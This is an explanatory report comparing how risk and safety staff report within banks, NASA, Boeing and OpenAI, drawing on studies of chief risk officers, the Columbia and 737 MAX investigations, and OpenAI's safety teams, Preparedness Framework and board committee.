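| The bank has a CRO or an equivalent officer | 81% |
| That person is an executive officer | 40% |
| That person is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| That person's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
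| The committee meets more often than the average for that year | 44% |

They combined the six components into one number by principal component analysis, which sets the weights so that a single weighted sum captures as much of the variation among the banks as possible. Components that tend to rise and fall together get more weight, so the researchers do not have to decide whether pay matters more than committee meetings. They recalculated the weights every year, using only that year's information.

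Pay was the hardest component to measure, because companies have to publish it only for their five best-paid executives. If the CRO was not one of them, the researchers assumed a ratio just below that of the fifth. If the bank had no CRO, they used the finance chief's pay where they could find it, so a bank without a risk officer could still get a decent score for that officer's pay. The researchers argue that their results therefore understate the benefit of a strong risk function, and report that the results were stronger when they gave such banks a score of zero.

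The main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 12 days). On those days, the average bank's shares fell 4.7 percent. When the index rose by one standard deviation (0.28, roughly the gap between National City and Capital One before the crisis), tail risk the next year was 5.4 percent lower, which would reduce a 4.7 percent fall to about 4.4 percent. A stricter calculation compared each bank only with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between banks, such as a cautious culture. Tail risk was then 13.2 percent lower, which would reduce the fall to about 4.1 percent. These effects are modest and much more plausible than those Aebi and colleagues found.

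Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. In other years the index was unrelated to share returns, so shareholders seem to have noticed the benefit only during the crisis.

Before the crisis, JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 on the index and Wells Fargo 1.27, while Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, scored 0.48. Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average, but came close to failing in 2008 before Wells Fargo bought it.

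One of the outcomes, how many mortgage-backed securities without a government guarantee a bank held, is close to a decision. These assets were at the centre of the crisis, and a CRO who saw the danger in 2006 could have urged the bank to sell them. Banks with a higher index at first appeared to hold fewer, but the difference stopped being statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks. The study's evidence that banks with strong risk functions came through the crisis in better shape is therefore stronger than its evidence that they made this decision differently.

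Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether stronger risk management itself lowers tail risk. They found that the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, a crisis year, did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, and had weaker risk functions in the following years. This suggests that risk-taking and weak controls both come from a bank's settled way of doing business, which the index would then partly reflect. To address this problem, they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower tail risk remained. The method works only if whatever led those other banks to strengthen their risk management affected a bank's later risk solely through its own risk function. That is doubtful, because a 1999 law let banks expand into new kinds of business and probably affected large banks more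 than small ones.

None of the six components measures a reporting line. A second version of the index adds whether the main management-level risk committee reports to the board instead of the chief executive, but not whether the CRO does. The results were similar, but the researchers do not estimate the effect of the committee's reporting line separately.

They separated the chief risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid risk officer. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure alone was significantly linked to tail risk. The board's interest in risk may therefore matter at least as much as the officer's rank.

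### Risk officers who favoured derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Dobbin (2017) and his fellow sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. They report that around 2000, regulators tried to restrain risk-taking and many banks appointed chief risk officers (CROs), yet banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then soared. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a loan, a share or a currency. The researchers concluded that the CROs had contributed to the increase in these holdings.

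The first reason they give is risk officers' own interests. A risk officer who only turns down proposals is not very popular in a bank, and shareholders were demanding higher returns. According to the American Sociological Association, Pernell thinks that chief risk officers "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits by shrinking the safety margins that banks kept below their risk limits. They began to seek the highest return for a given amount of measured risk. Derivatives were useful because they let a bank adjust its risk precisely.

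Suppose a bank's board has decided it can bear a loss of $100 million in a bad year. The traders, who do not trust their own estimates, usually keep the estimated loss around $70 million. A new CRO brings better models, buys derivatives that offset some of the risk, and shows that the bank can expand until its estimated loss is $95 million. The bank never exceeds its limit, and its profits rise. But if the models underestimate losses by a third, the true loss is above $140 million, whereas it would have been about $105 million had the traders stayed at their old level.

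The second reason is moral licensing, psychologists' term for the tendency to behave less carefully after doing something responsible. In an article from the University of Toronto, Pernell suggests that once a bank appointed a CRO, other managers believed someone was already handling risk and saw less reason to watch their own. A visible risk officer could then make a bank less careful even if the officer's own advice was sound.

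Either reason would limit what a better reporting line can do. Kaplan and Mikes warned that risk managers who sit beside traders may begin to think like them. According to Dobbin and his co-authors, risk experts already aimed to raise returns when they arrived, so reporting to headquarters or to the board would not have prevented this. Reporting to the board might even have strengthened that aim, if directors shared the shareholders' wish for higher returns. And if other managers relax because a CRO exists, giving the CRO a more impressive position might make them relax further.

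Banks may have hired a CRO because they were planning to expand in derivatives. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with a high index had derivatives for trading with a face value averaging 1.8 times their assets, compared with 0.3 times for the others. Much of that gap reflects size, since large banks trade more derivatives and also have stronger risk functions. Within the same bank, growth in derivatives trading did not predict a stronger risk function the following year. This is some evidence against the idea that expansion led banks to hire CROs, although a bank could still have appointed one before a planned expansion began.

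It is also unclear how dangerous the additional derivatives were. A bank can use them to protect itself as well as to speculate, and their face value is usually far greater than what the bank could lose. Tail risk is a more direct measure of danger, and it was lower at banks with strong risk functions.

The two studies may both be right, because they measure different things. Dobbin and his co-authors examine what happened after a bank appointed a CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measure how much standing the officer had and how active the board's committee was. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a CRO or a similar officer, but only about a third of these officers were among the five best-paid executives. It could well be that appointing a CRO encourages others to relax, but that an officer with real standing and an attentive board still reduce risk. No study here tests whether both effects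 occur together.

### How risk managers gained influence in two banks

Over about five years, Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo observed how risk managers changed people's minds at two British banks, which they call Saxon Bank and Anglo Bank. Statistics on pay and titles do not show this. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2015) focuses on toolmaking, their term for building reports, models and forecasting exercises and then altering them until decision makers find them useful.

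The researchers distinguish two ways a risk manager can fall short. A technical champion builds sophisticated models that few executives understand or use. Executives listen to a trusted adviser, but the adviser depends on personal relationships and lacks tools that would extend the advice beyond them. The most influential risk managers, whom the researchers call engaged toolmakers, had tools that executives could use and discussed in person what the results meant. The risk managers at Saxon Bank came much closer to this than those at Anglo Bank, and gained more influence over important decisions.

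Both banks had established risk departments, so having one cannot explain the difference between them. The finding also fits Shell, where Wack had access to the managing directors from the start but had to redesign his scenarios before managers could use them. Two banks are too few to show that tools and personal contact matter more than formal position. Access and useful reports also support each other, since a manager with no access to the executives would have little chance to learn which report they needed, and one who keeps producing useful reports will probably be invited back.

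### A law that required two reporting lines

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve, which supervises these companies, added a rule for those with at least $50 billion. From January 2015 they had to have a CRO who reports directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. The rule also requires the CRO's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk.

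Congress raised the threshold for risk committees to $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve revised its rules the following year but still required banks of that size to have a CRO with both reporting lines.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studies 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compares banks that the Act forced to create a committee or appoint a CRO with banks large enough to face the same requirement that already had one. Other parts of the Act presumably affected both groups, so the difference between their changes in risk should come from the new committee or officer.

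After the Act, risk fell both at the 14 banks that had to create a risk committee and at the 38 that already had one, but it did not fall more at the 14. A second test compared banks just above $10 billion with banks just below, and also found no significant effect. The only sign that requiring a chief risk officer had an effect was contrary to the law's aim. Daily share price volatility fell less at banks that had to appoint one, by 23 percent of the typical level.

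That last result depends on a comparison of four banks with 19 others, and it can be explained by the crisis. The paper's charts show that risk rose more during the crisis at banks that already had a committee or a CRO, so their risk had further to fall when markets calmed. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent harm from CROs was no longer significant. They could not compare banks on either side of the $50 billion threshold because only three suitable banks were close enough to it.

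The study has a more basic limit on the question of reporting lines. The law created an almost ideal experiment for testing a board-level reporting line, but the researchers could not tell from public filings whether a CRO reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee. They could observe only whether the bank had an executive with "risk" in the title.

The results for committees are more informative, and they suggest that a legal requirement was not enough to change banks' risk on average. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have created a committee and given it no power. They also suggest that closer attention to risk led some banks to take less of it and others to take more, which would leave the average unchanged. The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in banks' filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but it did not rise significantly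 more at the banks that had to change to comply with the law.

The findings are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. A bank that chooses to pay its CRO well and put experienced directors on its risk committee probably wants their advice, but one that appoints them to satisfy a regulator may not.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, was large enough for the rule to apply. Its CRO stepped down in April 2022, and the bank had no permanent successor until around the end of the year. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

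The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, describes problems that began well before the vacancy. The bank had exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Managers had also removed some of the protection against rising rates to keep short-term profits up. The review found that the board did not receive adequate information about risk from management and did not hold management accountable.

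A warning can disappear when managers change the assumptions behind it, as happened in April 2022. The bank's models indicated too much interest-rate risk, and managers responded by changing an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. The new assumption made the risk look smaller, although the bank still held the same bonds and owed the same deposits. A CRO with a direct line to the risk committee would have been well placed to tell directors about the change, and this is probably the strongest argument that the empty post mattered.

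Still, the bank had a CRO during most of the years in which it exceeded its limits, and the rule already gave the CRO access to the board. Supervisors were also warning the bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had also bought most of the bonds before the CRO left. A prompt replacement could have pressed the bank to raise capital or protect itself against further losses, but would have arrived too late to make it reconsider the purchases before interest rates rose.

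## NASA and Boeing: safety engineers who depended on the programmes they checked

The bank studies relied on public filings, which rarely record what a risk officer said or who heard it. Accident investigators can read e-mails, listen to recordings of meetings and question the people involved, so two aerospace cases show in much more detail how warnings pass through an organisation: the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. At both NASA and Boeing, many of the people who checked safety depended for their budget or pay on the programme they were checking. Both organisations later changed this, which allows a rough comparison of before and after.

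### Who paid NASA's safety staff

After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, a presidential commission called for a new safety office at NASA headquarters. Its head was to report to NASA's top official, the Administrator, and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July but withheld the direct authority. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each human space flight centre kept its own safety organisation under its own director. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that these organisations got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA left the arrangement in place.

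By 2003 the headquarters office mainly wrote policy and gave advice. The shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one person and bought further safety work from the centres, so the programme's budget affected how much checking it received. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, the head of the shuttle safety division represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time. Before each launch he ran a review meant to give headquarters an independent opinion, in which he had to assess his own activities.

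Much of NASA's safety staff reported to a centre's director, as a central unit would. In practice it was closer to an embedded unit, because a safety manager who annoyed the shuttle programme's managers could lose the funding for his staff.

### Three requests for a photograph

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

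| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, chair of the group that reviewed launch films | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | Hale asked a Defense Department representative on 22 January to start planning |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called the Defense Department to find out what a request would involve |
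| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, for the team analysing the strike | Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate | Shack told him the next day that the programme was not asking for outside help |

Rocha's team, the Debris Assessment Team, needed a picture of the damage. It was estimating the damage with a model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. The engineers knew that the model overestimated damage from small pieces, and they assumed that it also overestimated the damage from the foam.

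On 22 January Austin told Linda Ham about the requests. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which had the authority to make decisions during the flight. She asked four other managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the investigators obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the images showed damage.

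The engineers took this as a refusal of their own request, although Ham later said she had not known about it. A manager at United Space Alliance had told the team's other leader that the programme would seek images only for a "mandatory need". To demonstrate one, the team had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged, which it could not do without the images. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

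On 24 January the team presented its analysis to Don McCormack, who managed the room of engineers supporting the flight. The briefing took 40 minutes, and so many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. McCormack then summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham asked whether the damage would require more than repairs after landing. The official minutes left out the debris strike. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

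The engineers who wanted the images had some independence from the shuttle programme. Rocha worked for Johnson's engineering directorate, which had its own chain of command. His team sent its request through that chain partly because programme managers had given it little guidance. Those managers then treated the request as something the engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the most compelling reason for the poor communication was that the team had no direct connection to the Mission Management Team.

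Safety staff attended the meetings of all the groups involved but hardly spoke. One headquarters safety manager, Mike Card, raised the question of getting images of the shuttle with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official. O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. He worked at headquarters, so dependence on the programme's money does not fully explain his answer. But he had no authority over the flight, and his organisation had little ability to analyse the damage itself.

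On 27 January a manager at Johnson asked several of the engineers, including Rocha, whether the damage threatened the flight. All agreed that it did not, but most still wanted pictures. Even with a perfect reporting line, Ham would therefore have received only a reassurance with very large uncertainties and a request for pictures. The pictures might have mattered a great deal, because a study for the investigators concluded that another shuttle could conceivably have rescued the crew if managers had learned of the damage within about a week of launch.

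### A technical authority outside the programme

The investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards and have the sole right to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The investigators also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct authority over the whole shuttle safety organisation.

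These proposals went further than changing a reporting line, because they took from the shuttle programme the power to waive technical requirements that threatened its own schedule. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, objected that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

The model came partly from the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the people responsible for technical requirements do not manage the budget or schedule. The investigators also praised the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force. Launches it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Independent checking may explain some of that gap, but the two groups probably also differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets.

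NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003, funded by headquarters, and then gave technical authority to the agency's chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. Within a few years, NASA had moved that authority to engineering, safety and medical staff at its field centres, who could take a disagreement up their own chains of command as far as the Administrator.

Under the new arrangement, O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery at a review in June 2006, because part of the tank could still shed foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to their reasons and decided to launch. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and Discovery returned safely.

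O'Connor deferred to the programme in 2003 but formally opposed it three years later. This comes unusually close to comparing the same person under two arrangements, although the deaths of seven astronauts may have changed his behaviour more than the new rules did. His warning reached Griffin, who had the authority to decide, and who understood and discussed it before accepting the risk. The safe landing does not prove Griffin right, since a flight with a serious chance of disaster will still usually succeed.

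The shuttle's later record is equally weak evidence. It flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss, but it had lost two of its first 113 flights, and at that unimproved rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is still (111/113)^22, or about 68 percent. It had also flown 87 safe missions between the incomplete reforms of 1986 and the loss of Columbia.

In 2017 Congress's auditors found that some officials with technical authority over NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule also had duties in the programmes building them. This exposed the officials to pressure over cost and schedule, which could erode their independence. The auditors recommended separating the roles and noted that the Columbia investigators had criticised similar arrangements.

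In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule suffered thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA was not satisfied that engineers understood the fault and brought it back empty. With Columbia, by contrast, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. But NASA's choice was also easier with Starliner, because a SpaceX capsule could carry the astronauts.

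NASA had nonetheless launched the astronauts in a capsule with serious faults. In 2026 it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). Wicho's *La NASA publica un informe sobre la Starliner* (2026) describes NASA's report as unflattering to both Boeing and the agency. No astronauts will fly in the capsule before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

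### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. During the 737 MAX programme, Boeing selected these employees and its managers supervised them. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed such employees and dealt with them directly. Boeing confirmed to FlightGlobal that its engineers reported up through separate business units, including Commercial Airplanes. The business that wanted to sell an aircraft could therefore control the careers of the engineers checking it for the FAA.

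The MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's readings. False readings set it off repeatedly in both crashes, which killed 346 people. A US House of Representatives committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that an engineer with delegated authority had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Other delegated engineers knew about the slow response but did not tell the FAA.

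The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegated employees who replied, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. Many of them evidently felt their dependence on Boeing, but the survey does not show that fear kept anyone quiet about MCAS. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and engineers who believed this might have seen nothing to report.

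A direct line to the FAA would not have guaranteed a better decision. The same committee described how FAA managers overruled their own specialists, who thought the MAX's rudder cables needed more protection from engine debris.

### The 2019 change and the expert panel

In September 2019, after a five-month review, Boeing's board recommended that engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. The unit of employees who act for the FAA would move under a new vice president for product and services safety (Boeing, 2019). Beth Pasztor, who took that post, would report to both the chief engineer and a new board committee (The Japan Times, 2019). Her group would also investigate concerns that employees raised anonymously.

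The safety organisation gained a reporting line to the board, and the delegated employees' organisation no longer answered to the business whose aircraft they checked, although those employees still worked for Boeing. The change did little to shorten the reporting chain for ordinary engineers. Boeing said its chief engineer led 57,000 engineers in 2023. If each manager supervised ten people, there would be four layers of managers between the chief engineer and most of those engineers.

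A 2020 law required the FAA to convene an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its delegated organisation. The panel's 24 members, who came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and manufacturers, reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 they reported that the reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with delegated employees or retaliate against them. Managers could still do so, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing would use to decide whom to put on temporary unpaid leave.

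According to these findings, Boeing had only partly changed the reporting line. Employees in a separate safety organisation could still have reason to worry about what other managers thought of them. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that some employees doubted whether their reports would stay confidential. Its evidence shows where retaliation was possible, but not how often it happened.

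In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The employee accused of this worked outside the delegated organisation, so moving that organisation had not shielded its members from people elsewhere in Boeing. Boeing paid the fine in 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

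The FAA has also begun to let Boeing do more of its own safety checks. Since September 2025 Boeing has been allowed to issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a task the FAA took over after the crashes. In November 2026 the transport department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers, while the agency was returning more authority to Boeing, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

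### Culture, schedules and budgets

Other causes may have mattered more than reporting lines. The Columbia investigators wrote that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. They also pointed to tight budgets and deadlines. The shuttle's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade, and NASA had committed itself to launching a part of the space station on 19 February 2004. By December 2002 there was no slack left in the schedule. Ham was also responsible for preparing the next flight, which NASA would have had to delay if it decided that foam was a serious danger.

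Shared beliefs mattered too. Foam had hit shuttles many times without causing disaster, and engineers and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off in October 2002, NASA flew the next mission without finding out why. Ham, who had attended the review that approved that flight, reread the argument for flying during Columbia's mission and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". Safety staff with a separate budget might well have accepted the same argument, because almost everyone else had.

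Boeing was under similar pressure. It was competing with a new version of Airbus's A320 and had agreed to charge Southwest Airlines $1 million less per MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots. This gave people in many parts of the company a reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

The years between the two shuttle accidents support this view less strongly than they seem to. NASA created a headquarters safety office in 1986, and its safety staff had fallen silent again by 2003. But NASA had never given the office the authority or funding that the commission wanted, so its failure is weak evidence of how a fully independent office would have performed. Culture and budgets are plausible reasons why NASA resisted independence for 17 years.

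The two explanations overlap. Schedule pressure reached NASA's safety staff partly through their funding, and it could reach Boeing's delegated engineers through the managers who set their pay. A different reporting line can reduce that pressure on the people who give warnings, but the people who decide still face it. In the 2006 launch review, for example, O'Connor and Scolese could object openly, but Griffin still had a space station to finish before the shuttle retired.

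Boeing's next serious accident began in a factory, where the 2019 change had barely had any effect. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not replaced four bolts. American accident investigators concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Moving engineers under the chief engineer could hardly have corrected that. But Pasztor's organisation was responsible for all aspects of product safety and had a line to the board, and this was not enough to get the factory's problems fixed in time.

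## OpenAI: from separate safety teams to safety under the head of research

After their accidents, NASA and Boeing moved many of the people who check safety further from the programmes they check. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did the opposite. In 2023 one of the leaders of its main long-term safety team sat on the board. By the summer of 2026 its safety staff reported to a vice president who was also responsible for research. Over the next few months OpenAI paused training, delayed one model and cancelled another on safety grounds. The new reporting line may not explain these decisions, because the same summer also brought a public security failure, questions from government and preparations to sell shares.

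### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on the AI industry, the team had less than four years to work out how to keep AI systems safe once they are more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but *Fortune* later reported that the team never got this share. Safety researchers who have to ask for computing power depend on managers who also want it for products, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme's budget.

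Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Few departing employees had criticised OpenAI so openly, partly because its exit agreements barred them from criticising it for life. Those agreements caused an outcry a day after Leike's statement. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose shares they had already earned, often most of their total pay. The practice dated from 2019 or earlier, and until it came to light, outsiders could infer very little from a quiet departure. It became public only because a former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign.

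AGI Readiness, a smaller team, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, said his advice was meant for executives and the board, so he had better access than most of the risk staff in earlier cases. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. OpenAI moved his staff to other teams, and some of their projects went to a new team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam.

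Brundage is a poor example of a silenced adviser. He left partly because he found the limits on what he could publish too tight, but he also told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. One commentator inferred that he had given up on executives listening, but he did not say so himself. It is unclear which decisions his advice changed.

### A board that dismissed the chief executive

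In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a safety leader, had a vote on that board, which gave him about as direct a line to the top as an organisation can offer.

That November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, changed sides, and Altman was back within a week.

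The directors gave few details at the time. In a podcast interview in May 2024, one of them, Helen Toner, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, published two months earlier, had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. Both accounts can be true, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety processes lose trust in him and cannot oversee safety.

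The board had the formal right to remove Altman but could not keep him out, because the company could not run without the employees who wanted him back. Any later director who considers overruling management knows that this attempt failed.

### Preparedness and its changing heads

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to test whether new models had abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Obsolete reported that OpenAI replaced the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, without a public announcement, and that the successor disclosed his own move on LinkedIn weeks after it happened. A former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". In April 2025 a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work. Eight months later OpenAI was advertising for a new head of Preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI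 hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

| Period | Head of Preparedness | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He became an intern on a healthcare team |
| Spring 2025 to early 2026 | None that OpenAI named | OpenAI recruited a head from its competitor Anthropic |
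| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to study AI that improves itself |

Few of these heads had time to build the personal standing that Wack had at Shell, and the written procedure lasted longer than any of them stayed in the job.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

That procedure is a safety framework, an AI developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each area it sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which OpenAI must have stronger safeguards.

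Under the framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until it has.

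Staff run automated tests on a model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes changes. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the decision. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it and demand information.

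The advisory group is therefore a central unit with no right to make decisions. The executives it advises choose its members and chair for one-year terms and can decline to reappoint them. They can also decide without it, because the group has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Unlike the chief risk officer of a large American bank, the group has no right under the framework to take a disagreement to the board committee. OpenAI's directors rely mainly on executives to tell them about disputes, although employees can report suspected violations of the framework under a separate policy.

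When OpenAI created the board committee in May 2024, its members included Altman and several senior employees, so it was not very independent. By September Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

### The undertakings to two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but must pursue a stated mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups, has tracked whether OpenAI keeps them.

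Several commitments strengthen the reporting line to the board. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can observe that board's meetings. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release. On paper, this gives it decision-making power that neither the advisory group nor any safety team at OpenAI has.

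In May 2026 Kolter testified, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that management had not resisted. This is the best evidence that a board-level reporting line has changed decisions at OpenAI, because it is sworn testimony about particular requests. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or who had warned it.

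Other evidence suggests that the committee has limited means of overseeing the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help them. Apart from Kolter, every nonprofit director also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit by late October 2026, but had not named one by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. These gaps in the public record are real, though the campaigners opposed much of the restructuring and tend to read such gaps unfavourably.

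OpenAI also did not revise the Preparedness Framework after the restructuring, so the framework still did not include the commitment that the committee could halt a release. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complied with new disclosure laws. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain considers the new document weaker, partly because it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

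### Safety moves into research

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. In March it moved safety staff under Mark Chen, its chief research officer.

In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, announced that he was leaving. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, according to *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, an article on the technology news site TNW. Safety testers then probably reported up to Altman through Jain, Glaese and Chen, although OpenAI has not published an organization chart.

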